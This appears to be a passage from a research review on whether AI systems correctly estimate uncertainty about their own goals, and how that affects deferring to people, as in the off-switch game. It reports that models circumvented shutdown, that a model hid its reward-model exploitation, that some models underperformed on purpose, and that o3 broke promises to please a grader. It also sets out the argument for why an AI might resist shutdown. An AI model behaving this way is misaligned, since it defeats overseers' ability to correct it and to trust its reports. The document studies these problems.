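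Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of J members makes a shared error c plus an independent error u of its own. Then

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second line. The members' scores alone provably can't identify it, because a shared error looks exactly like a real difference in quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for training, where the language model approaches the one that the ensemble members' shared bias would produce as the ensemble grows.

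In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, an ensemble of four reward models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By their formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between the members' errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of members would be equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they used another reward model as the standard of quality, and they show that noise in such a standard looks exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

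A further test used mathematics problems with checkable answers. Averaging the scores of five reward models selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single model, and no other way of combining them was clearly better. The model that wrote the answers was small and solved only about 3% of the problems, so the result may not carry over to stronger models.

Many systems subtract a penalty for disagreement from the average score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious reward from the whole posterior:

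−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty in training. If the posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The Gaussian version can fail when the members split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 1 and two give it −1. With β at 0.1, the exact formula gives −0.84, but the Gaussian version gives −2.96, far below the lowest reward any member gave. With only five members, the estimate of σ² has a typical error of about 71%. If all the members share an error, σ² is near zero and the σ²/(2β) penalty nearly disappears.

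Ensemble members can share errors because inference is approximate or because the model of human choices is wrong. Members with the same pretraining may cover only a small part of the exact posterior, and the gain from separate pretraining runs suggests that this approximation error is real. But if the people who compared responses tended to choose flattering ones, a model that treats their choices as evidence of quality would favour flattery even with exact inference. Adding members would not correct this, but checking against known answers or modelling people's choices better could.

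## What language models can report about their own goals

Researchers can read a reward-learning system's posterior directly because its designers built it in. A language model has no built-in formula for estimating its own goals, so most of the evidence comes from asking the model about itself and checking the answers against its behaviour. Premise 1 holds only if those answers draw on a distribution over the goals the model might have.

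### Accuracy and calibration

A self-report is accurate if it matches what the model does. Self-reports are calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of reports made with 70% confidence are true.

Suppose developers train 100 copies of the assistant that books flights, and 90 end up pursuing low fares and 10 short journeys. The copies might describe themselves in any of these ways:

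| What each copy reports | Reports that are right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Low fares", with certainty | 90% | 100% |
| "Low fares", 90% sure | 90% | 90% |
| Its own goal, 60% sure | 100% | 60% |

Copies that report low fares as their goal with 100% confidence are usually right but overconfident. Copies that name their own goal with 60% confidence are always right but underconfident. Copies that report low fares with 90% confidence are calibrated, but their reports reflect only what is typical of the group.

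Studies of self-reports usually measure accuracy with a correlation, which doesn't account for confidence or scale. A model that reported every preference at half its true strength would still get a perfect score.

There is less evidence on calibration. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict properties of their own behaviour made calibrated predictions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models were well calibrated about whether their answers were correct. But as Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability*, a model could make such judgements from common sense or from the answer itself, without knowing how it produced that answer.

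Post-training can also change a model's apparent confidence without changing its knowledge. For example, after diversity collapse, when a model's answers become less varied, how often it gives an answer no longer measures its confidence in that answer.

If the model states a number instead, the result depends on how training scores that number. Suppose its internal estimate gives a 70% probability that it pursues low fares. Let c be the probability it states, and let the reward be minus the squared error. The average reward is

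−0.7(1 − c)² − 0.3c²

which is highest at c = 0.7, so honesty is the best policy. If raters also prefer confident answers, and this adds kc to the reward, the best value becomes 0.7 + k/2. With k at 0.4, the model learns to say 90% while its internal estimate stays at 70%.

### Models with preferences chosen by researchers

One way to check a model's self-reports is to give it a preference and then ask about it. Betley and colleagues did this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025) by fine-tuning models on examples that showed a tendency but never described it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how models trained to make risky choices described their predisposition as risk-seeking when asked how they choose between lotteries.

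Plunkett and colleagues see two possible explanations. The models may have had access to their tendency to seek risk, or the training that created this tendency may also have made them describe themselves as risk-seeking. In a follow-up experiment, other researchers instilled the tendency using only a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's activations, and the model could still report it. This is consistent with the choices and the report having a shared cause, but a vector that only made the idea of risk more prominent might have the same effect.

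Plunkett and colleagues asked for more precise reports. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 choices made on behalf of 100 characters. Each character weighed five attributes by random amounts between −100 and 100. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, weighing attributes such as floor area and ceiling height. The training data never included the weights.

The researchers used each model's new choices to infer the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and learned weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense can't explain these correlations, because the weights were random and the original models' reports correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. After the models were trained on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for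 the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The highest correlation anyone has found for people is about 0.80.

A model uses these weights when it plays a character, so they are indirect evidence about any goals of its own. Each report was also a single number with no stated confidence. The reports show that a model can know roughly where a preference lies, but they don't show whether the model has a distribution around that value.

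#### Preferences that a model cannot yet report

A model can also act on a preference long before it can describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-32B on the same kind of task. Early in training, its choices already correlated with the target weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained on self-reports. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but their reports did not become accurate, and the reports of the four- and eight-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

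To find the cause, the researchers removed the trained changes layer by layer. They found that the later version's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early version's did. They hypothesize that a model can report a preference only if it is stored early enough for the model's existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. In a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, restricting training to the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate.

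They also compared which parts of the network mattered for choosing and for reporting, in 32 pairs of models trained on the same character. The similarity between the tasks averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. This suggests that accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices. However, all the models with accurate reports were built on the later version of Qwen3-32B and all the others on the early version, so other differences between the versions could contribute to the gap.

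#### Training a model to describe itself

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, such as downplaying fire risks. They then trained a single add-on, called an adapter, that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their behaviour less than 10% of the time. With it, the smallest model described new behaviours 38% of the time, and one with 14 billion parameters did so 77% of the time.

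A model can describe its behaviour and still leave out the goal behind it. One test model had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide this. It reported 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and 2 without the adapter, but it never reported that it was optimising for reward-model scores. The model may have had no estimate of this goal, or its training in concealment may have suppressed the answer.

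The adapter also produces false reports. In two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of its responses described such underperformance, compared with 16% in similar models without that behaviour. If the two kinds of model were equally common, one such response would raise the probability of deliberate underperformance from 50% to only 68%.

### Self-reports that describe AI assistants in general

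Models' reports are much less accurate for tendencies that researchers have not deliberately instilled. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One evaluation asked a model to predict, for each of many academic subjects, how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, although its actual rate varied.

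The researchers compared such predictions with others that did not depend on the model knowing itself.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.28 |
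| Other models on themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Its answers about itself correlated almost as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with its own (0.27). In some evaluations nearly all the reliable variation was specific to the model, so a model with self-knowledge would have had something to report. Three frontier models did no better than smaller ones, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

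The one difference the word "you" made was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, which is a calibration error in their own favour.

Showing a model a record of its past behaviour raised the correlation from 0.04 to 0.19, but another model given the same record reached 0.28. Fine-tuning on such records helped some models predict their own behaviour better in narrow cases. It also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

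These results are compatible with the more positive findings of Plunkett and colleagues. The weight a model gives to ceiling height affects each choice between condos, so the network may represent it while choosing. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations exists only as a pattern in the model's policy, not represented in any single pass through the network. If so, a model might be able to report a goal that it uses directly in its choices, but not one that only summarises its habits.

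### Which of two objectives a model follows

Researchers can also test for a goal without relying on the model's description of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models pursue what their developers intend or what is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. These two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, as do reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end of a CoinRun level.

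To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on the preferences. If each copy then tended to write in the style that the grader in its documents rewards, the model was following the grader.

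The researchers applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The balance between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

In a second experiment, the model had to choose between honesty and finishing a task. It had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to complete the work.

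| Stage of training | Promise broken, grader believed to reward completion | Promise broken, grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader's. The late model's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A test with falsified reports gave a similar result. The evidence comes from one training run, and fine-tuning on the documents could have changed the models in other ways.

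The difference of 78 percentage points measures how far behaviour in one task depends on a belief about someone else's preferences. It is not a 78% probability that the model's goal is to please the grader. A model could follow the grader in almost every case and still have no estimate of its own goal, or a wrong one.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, to please a known authority. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also compares what these models said with what they did.

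| Authority the model was trained to please | Names it when asked directly | Acts on its preference in new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 99% | 67% |
| Users | 82% | 72% |
| OpenAI's leadership | 94% | 70% |

All three models named the right authority, and they did so more consistently than they obeyed it. If their answers were treated as predictions of their own behaviour, they would be overconfident by 10 to 32 percentage points. However, the models did not state probabilities, and they may have learned to repeat a description from their training data, which included reasoning that presented pleasing the authority as the model's own aim.

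Another weakness of direct questions is that a model can recognise them as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt instead of instilling them, the increase during o3's training disappeared. Five other evaluations, including one that asked models which authority they optimise for, also gave no consistent order. When the user's message stated the conflict, GPT-5.5 sided with the grader by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When the researchers added a one-line prefix encouraging reasoning about the evaluation, it sided slightly against the grader in both.

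### Explanations of a confident self-report

Suppose an assistant says it is 99% sure its goal is to serve its user. Premises 1 and 4 together would explain this as the result of a narrow internal distribution over goals. But the assistant might instead be imitating how people or assistants talk, or repeating a character description from its training. It might also have no estimate and give whatever answer the wording of the question suggests.

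Blandfort and Pawar's results favour imitation as the explanation for models' reports of many ordinary tendencies, since the answers were stable but generic. Imitation can also look like self-knowledge. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses a model that seemed to identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its outputs are. Later work showed that its answers followed the style of the text it had written, whatever the setting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) both describe models that predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. But the latter also reports that a model's judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

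Three experiments would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Change the goal by training on choices alone | Ask about AI assistants in general | Edit the activations that carry the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal estimate of the goal | Report follows the new goal | Answer differs if the model is unusual | Report changes |
| Imitation of assistants | Report stays the same | Same answer | Report stays the same |
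| Trained description of a character | Report keeps to the description | Answer may differ | Report stays the same |
| No estimate | Report unrelated to the goal and sensitive to wording | No consistent difference | No consistent change |

The first experiment is not enough by itself. If training on choices changes which character the model plays, as the persona selection model suggests, it could also change how the model describes itself. The edit gives stronger evidence, as long as it changes the goal and not the general topic of conversation.

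Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue for a stricter standard, under which an introspective report must depend on internal information that the input does not reveal and must come from a representation of the model's own states. In one of their experiments, models had to detect whether researchers had tampered with their activations. Four open-weight models often reported tampering when there had been none and an unusual prompt had pushed them towards a concept instead. They seem to have detected something odd without identifying its cause.

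By this standard, the study by Plunkett and colleagues meets the first condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the second, because fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the model's preferences that the model later looked up. Premise 1 does not require introspection in this strict sense, because a model's stored belief about its own goal could still be too narrow.

Even an accurate internal estimate of a model's goal might be a single value with no uncertainty. Researchers could test this by showing the model reliable evidence that it pursues a different goal, such as a record of its choices. A model that gave the other goal a 1% probability should become less sure to a degree that depends on the strength of the evidence, while a model with a single stored value should ignore the record or switch abruptly. The researchers would also need to show the same record to an outside model,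 since both models might be inferring the goal from the record alone.

### A test with many copies

A stronger test would compare models' estimates of their own goals with a known frequency. Researchers would train 200 copies of one language model to book flights, using data in which the cheapest flight is always also the fastest. The copies would differ only in their random seeds, and the data would contain no descriptions of the assistant's goal.

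The researchers would then offer each copy many choices between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one, and record which goal it follows. In separate conversations, without showing it those choices, they would ask it for the probability that it would put low fares first.

Suppose 140 copies pursue low fares and 60 pursue short journeys. Their answers could follow several patterns:

| What the answers reflect | Probability of low fares stated by the 140 | Probability of low fares stated by the 60 | Average squared error |
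|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the training process only | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Full knowledge of the copy's own goal | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| An estimate that has dropped the rarer goal | 99% | 99% | 0.29 |

A copy can give an answer other than 70% and still be well calibrated. 70% is the right answer for someone who knows how the copies were trained but has not examined this one. A copy that knows its own goal has more evidence and should move towards 100% or 0%, just as a person who has seen how a die landed should no longer give each side a probability of one in six.

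Partial self-knowledge would produce figures in between. Suppose each copy has an internal signal that indicates its goal correctly 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a copy whose signal points to low fares should give that goal a probability of

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 95%

and a copy whose signal points to short journeys should give low fares about 21%. Averaged over all the copies, these answers still come to 70%. A calibrated group must match the frequency on average, although its members need not. To detect overconfidence, the researchers would collect all the answers near 99% and check whether about 99% of them were right.

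They would also ask each copy about another copy trained in the same way. A copy with self-knowledge and a good understanding of its training should give a figure near 100% or 0% for itself and 70% for the other. A copy that gave the same answer to both questions would have shown no knowledge specific to itself. Repeating the experiment with data that produced a different frequency would distinguish knowledge of the training process from imitation, because an imitated answer should not change with the frequency.

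Two problems could spoil the test. If every copy learned the same goal, a copy reporting its own goal and one reporting only the usual outcome of training would give identical answers, so the researchers would need pilot runs to find two goals that both occur often. A copy might also choose the cheap flight 70% of the time, as the models trained to please an authority did with their targets. The researchers would then have to ask separately how often it chooses cheap flights and how uncertain it is about that rate.

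The results of Atkinson and colleagues suggest using a large model and continuing to train it after its choices have settled, because accurate reports may come later. If the copies still seemed unable to describe themselves accurately, the researchers could train an introspection adapter on half of them and test it on the rest. Better answers from the second half would mean that those copies contained information about their goals that ordinary questions had not revealed.

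## How misjudged uncertainty changes decisions to defer to people

Premise 5 is that an error in a system's distribution over goals changes what the system does. This matters most for safety when the system decides whether to defer to a person, because a system that underestimates its uncertainty may calculate no benefit from letting the person check its plan. Whether the error has this effect depends on how much time and effort asking takes, how reliable the person is and how much harm the plan could do.

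### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled deference as a game between a robot and a person. The robot has a plan that is worth U to the person, but it does not know U. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The person then allows the plan, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

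The robot's aim is to maximise the person's utility. A perfectly rational person allows the plan only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). Without waiting, the robot can get only the better of E[U] and 0. The gain from deferring is therefore

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The robot's expected gain from deferring is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad values of U. The person's decision is free information about the plan, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

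Now suppose the robot's belief about U is a Gaussian with a positive mean m and a standard deviation s. Without a veto the robot would act, so the gain is the average harm that the veto prevents:

E[max(−U, 0)] = ∫ (−u) p(u) du, taken over all u below 0

Substitute u = m + sz, where z has mean 0 and variance 1. The plan is harmful when z is below −m/s. Writing φ for the density of z and Φ for its cumulative probability, the integral becomes

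gain = s φ(m/s) − m Φ(−m/s)

The gain grows with s and shrinks towards zero as s does.

### A variance that is too small

Suppose the coin in CoinRun has moved, and a robot proposes to go for it. If a person vetoes the plan, the robot goes to the right-hand end instead. The plan is worth *a − b* more than the alternative, where *a* is the reward weight on reaching the coin and *b* is the weight on reaching the right-hand end. Suppose *a − b* has a mean of 1. Its exact variance is 3.8, but a mean-field fit gives 0.38 because it treats the two weights as independent.

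| Situation | Gain from deferring, exact posterior | Gain from deferring, mean-field fit |
|---|---|---|
| Infallible person, asking is free | 0.38 | 0.014 |
| Infallible person, asking costs 0.1 | 0.28 | −0.086 |
| Fallible person, asking is free | 0.19 | −0.21 |

In the first row, both robots defer, even though one is far too confident. In the second row, the robot with the exact posterior asks, and the robot with the mean-field fit acts. Under the exact posterior, the person loses 0.28 points on average when the robot acts without asking.

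With these numbers, asking is worthwhile whenever the variance is above about 1.1, so a robot that made a smaller error, such as understating the variance threefold, would still ask.

The fallible person in the third row follows the Boltzmann model with β at 1 and approves a plan worth one point only 73% of the time. The exact robot still gains from her judgement, but the overconfident robot expects her to do more harm than good. For a Gaussian belief, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is

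s² × (average sensitivity of her approval to U) − |m| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

A robot whose variance is too small gives too little weight to its own possible mistakes compared with the person's. Ignoring the person can be correct. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident robot would treat a competent adult in much the same way.

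The mean-field fit errs in the opposite direction on ordinary levels, where only *a + b* matters. Suppose an ordinary run has an expected value of 0.3 points after subtracting the effort involved, and asking loses the robot 0.1 points. With the exact variance of 0.2, deferring gains 0.07 points, so the robot should act without asking. With the mean-field variance of 0.38, the gain appears to be 0.12 points, so the robot asks when it should not.

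Unnecessary questions can also make the necessary ones less useful. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a case in which only the AI can see which of two situations it is in. If the AI asks in just one of them, the person can infer the situation from the question. If it asks in both, the person can't tell them apart, so they have to give the same answer either way and may shut down a good plan.

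Designers therefore can't fix the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when the variance of its belief matched that of the true posterior. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its value, which fell faster when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### A missed possibility

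A mean-field fit to a Gaussian posterior gives the correct expected value for each plan, but an approximation that drops one of the posterior's modes can get the sign of that value wrong.

Suppose a plan is worth +1 with a probability of 0.95 and −100 with a probability of 0.05. Its expected worth is

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05

An approximation that keeps only the first possibility has a reverse KL of 0.05 nats, because this divergence depends only on the weight of the possibility it keeps. A robot that relies on this approximation estimates the plan's value as +1.

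| Option | Worth under the exact posterior | Worth according to the robot that dropped the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −4.05 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask an infallible person, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The robot acts because asking appears to waste 0.1 points. The person loses an average of 4.9 points from this mistake, compared with 0.28 in the CoinRun example.

The approximation doesn't have to be accurate to prevent the mistake. If the penalty for asking is 0.1, the robot prefers asking to acting whenever it gives the disaster a probability above 0.1%. An approximation that put this probability at 0.2% instead of 5% would still lead the robot to ask.

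A robot using a Gaussian fitted by forward KL would err towards caution. The Gaussian has the correct mean of −4.05, but its standard deviation is 22, so it gives substantial probability to large gains that the posterior rules out. The robot would accept a loss of up to 6.9 points to ask, when the answer is worth only 0.95.

The self-estimate can create the same problem. Suppose a robot wants to serve its owner but should give a 5% probability to having learned a subtly wrong idea of what that involves. If the idea is wrong, the robot's plan would be harmful. If its self-estimate leaves out this possibility, the robot has no reason to ask her about the plan. But a robot that does not care about her interests might not ask even with a perfect self-estimate, because the incentive to defer in the off-switch game depends on the robot trying to maximise her utility.

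### Fitting the approximation to the decision

The missed disaster shows that a low KL divergence does not guarantee a good decision. *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* (Plummer, 2026) illustrates this general problem with a Gaussian posterior over four unknowns. The first two have a correlation of 0.70 and the last two a correlation of 0.35. An approximation that keeps only the stronger correlation has a reverse KL of 0.07 nats, and one that keeps only the weaker has 0.62. But if a decision depends only on the second pair, the approximation with the lower divergence leads to a choice whose expected loss is 0.12 above the minimum, while the other leads to the best choice.

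One reply is to choose the approximation by the decision it leads to, which Lacoste-Julien, Huszár and Ghahramani (2011) called loss-calibrated inference in *Approximate inference for the loss-calibrated Bayesian*. In their example, the operator of a nuclear power plant is unsure of its temperature. Shutting the plant down causes a moderate loss, while running it above a critical temperature causes a meltdown. The posterior has a large peak at safe temperatures and a small one around the critical temperature. A Gaussian fitted by reverse KL misses the small peak. One fitted by forward KL is broader but still gives too little probability to dangerous temperatures, which leads to the wrong decision.

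Their criterion picks the approximation q that minimises

(expected loss of the action that q recommends) − (expected loss of the best action)

where the exact posterior determines both expectations. In the example with a disaster, suppose the approximation can keep only one of the two possibilities. Reverse KL favours keeping the +1. Loss calibration favours keeping the −100, even though it is 19 times less probable. The robot would then do nothing, which is 0.85 points worse than asking but much better than acting.

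The criterion depends on the exact posterior, which the robot could not compute. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore proposed a practical algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step multiplies the posterior by M minus the loss of the current decision, where M is a constant larger than any possible loss, and fits q to the result by reverse KL. The second picks the best decision under q.

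The algorithm fails in this example. If the current decision is to act, the multiplication makes the disaster count for less, because acting has low utility in that case. If the current decision is to ask or do nothing, the two possibilities keep roughly their original weights of 0.95 and 0.05. Either way, an approximation limited to one possibility keeps the +1, so the robot decides to act. With a family that could represent both possibilities, the algorithm would be more likely to find the right decision.

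In experiments on 100 small synthetic data sets, the algorithm improved somewhat on a Laplace approximation when one kind of error carried a larger loss than the other. In one comparison, where the loss for a false positive was about a fifth of that for a false negative, it reduced a normalised measure of excess loss from 0.0099 to 0.0084. Expectation propagation reached 0.0011 without taking the losses into account, so using a better general-purpose approximation helped more than calibrating a poor one.

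Loss calibration also requires a loss that is fixed, known and bounded. When a system is uncertain about its goal, each candidate reward function specifies how bad each action would be, so a designer can write down the loss for any decision. But the designer has to know which decisions the system will face. A household robot faces too many to list, and an approximation tuned to vacuuming might drop a possibility that matters only when the robot handles medicine. The candidate reward functions must also include one that rates the disastrous outcome as bad.

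Vadera, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc loss-calibration for Bayesian neural networks*, instead make the correction afterwards, adjusting a finished approximation's predictions towards high-utility decisions, whatever inference method produced it. This avoids refitting the posterior, but if the approximation leaves out the possibility of the disaster, its predictions contain no evidence of that possibility for a correction based only on them to use.

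### Simulations with learned preferences

These examples use distributions chosen to make the errors visible. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tested less contrived cases in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew a random smooth utility function for a person and generated 30 noisy preferences from it. A robot used these preferences to estimate the function, then chose whether to implement a new option, keep the status quo or defer to the person.

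Researchers compared robots that used a MAP estimate, a Laplace approximation, expectation propagation, and a sampling-based version of the exact posterior. The robot with the MAP estimate never deferred. The other three chose each option at similar rates, and the sampling-based robot came closest to the optimal decisions. The researchers concluded that being approximately Bayesian is better than ignoring uncertainty.

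They also analysed the case where telling the robot her preferences, and answering when it defers to her, is a burden to the person. However small that burden, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. They conclude that a person who values her supervisory role should not count her own messages to the robot as a burden.

The three approximations differed only slightly, which counts against premise 5, but there are good reasons to expect this in this setting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any beliefs about the plan and the person's irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Approximations that agree on these five lead to the same choice, even if they differ in other ways. The Laplace approximation and expectation propagation both kept the correlations between the utilities of different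 options, so they could estimate the variance of the difference in utility between the new option and the status quo.

The simulations did not include a mean-field fit, although the paper lists variational approximation among the available methods. A fit that treated the utility of each option as a separate unknown could do much worse. Similar options have similar utilities in this model, so if the robot has many closely spaced options, the utilities of the other options nearly determine the utility of any one. The mean-field variance of each utility would then be close to zero, and the robot would behave almost like the one with the MAP estimate.

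The result could also fail if the posterior had several peaks. With one smooth utility function and this kind of noise, the posterior has a single peak, so the approximation had no second peak to drop. A robot that did not know which of two very different people it was serving would face a harder problem. The comparison also barely tested large, rare harms, because the utilities came from a Gaussian prior, which makes extreme values very improbable. Finally, it counted only how often each robot chose each option. Two robots could defer equally often but in different cases, and the count does not measure how harmful their mistakes were.

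It is also unclear whether language models decide to defer by anything like this calculation. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented a shutdown to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. The off-switch game gives no reason to expect this difference.

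### Relying on the most cautious plausible theory

A system can guard against a disaster without knowing in advance which decisions it will face. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024) propose a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too high a probability of harm. They compare it to a committee whose members have different theories about the world. A majority vote can overrule a member whose theory is correct. If the committee instead goes by the member who predicts the most harm, it can't underestimate the danger, as long as one member's theory is correct.

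To decide which theories are plausible, the method ranks them by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The main result is that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

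at every point in time. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts strongly against the truth. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the exact posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. If the true theory starts at 5%, for instance, there is a 95% chance that it never falls below 0.25%.

In the earlier example, suppose one theory has a posterior probability of 0.95 and predicts no harm, the other has 0.05 and predicts certain harm, and α is 0.04. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above 10%.

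| Guardrail | Estimated probability of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the exact posterior | 5% | Allows the action |
| Most cautious plausible theory, exact posterior | 100% | Blocks the action |
| Most cautious plausible theory, after the approximation has dropped the harmful one | 0% | Allows the action |

The guarantee thus depends on keeping the true theory in the posterior. An approximation can misstate the theory's probability considerably and still keep it above the cutoff, but if the approximation drops the theory, no positive α will restore it to the set of plausible theories. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error as an open problem. They suggest amortised inference for estimating the posterior, and note that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior.

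The method suits cases where the training data fit more than one goal equally well. The researchers consider two theories, one in which a signal means that harm has occurred and another in which it means that a device has recorded harm. While the device works, the theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value. Ordinary CoinRun levels likewise fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the right-hand end. If α is small enough, the guardrail keeps both theories and can block an action that is harmful under either.

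The guardrail can be too cautious. In a test, an agent chose repeatedly among ten actions, any of which could cause an explosion if its reward was too high. The 1,024 possible reward rules were few enough to list. With α close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action. With intermediate values of α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the posterior, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

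Later work develops this approach into a design called Scientist AI, a system that predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that Scientist AI should represent several competing explanations of its data, because otherwise its predictions can be wrong and overconfident.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, then ask whether training might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To get harmful actions past the guardrail, such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce one if such predictors are rare to begin with and training never rewards a prediction for its consequences.

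A dropped mode would produce this kind of coordinated error without any intent to deceive. A predictor that had lost one theory of what people value would underestimate harm on every question where only that theory predicted it. The proof would offer protection only if such predictors were rare among those that training reaches, and a method that tended to drop modes could make them common.

The guarantee is also relative to the exact posterior rather than the truth. Even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly can miss a danger if the data or the prior give little indication of it.

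### When an exact posterior stops deferring

Some critics argue that even perfect inference would not make a system defer for long. In the CoinRun example, one measurement of *a − b* with a noise variance of 1 would reduce the exact variance from 3.8 to 0.79. If the mean stayed at 1, the gain from deferring would drop from 0.38 to 0.06, and a robot that loses 0.1 by asking would stop asking.

The essay *updated deference* calls this the problem of fully updated deference. It describes an AI that considers three utility functions possible and believes that people know which is right. If the AI starts to pursue one of them and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it should infer that it chose wrongly and let them press the button. But it would do better to learn the right utility function by observing people and then pursue it without them. If it expects to do this later, it has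 a reason to avoid being shut down now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's veto. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide.

Making the AI's uncertainty permanent does not solve the problem. If the AI can learn nothing from people's behaviour about which utility function is right, it also learns nothing from their decision to shut it down, so it gains nothing by deferring. An AI that can't learn any more averages over the remaining possibilities and acts as if it had a single fixed goal.

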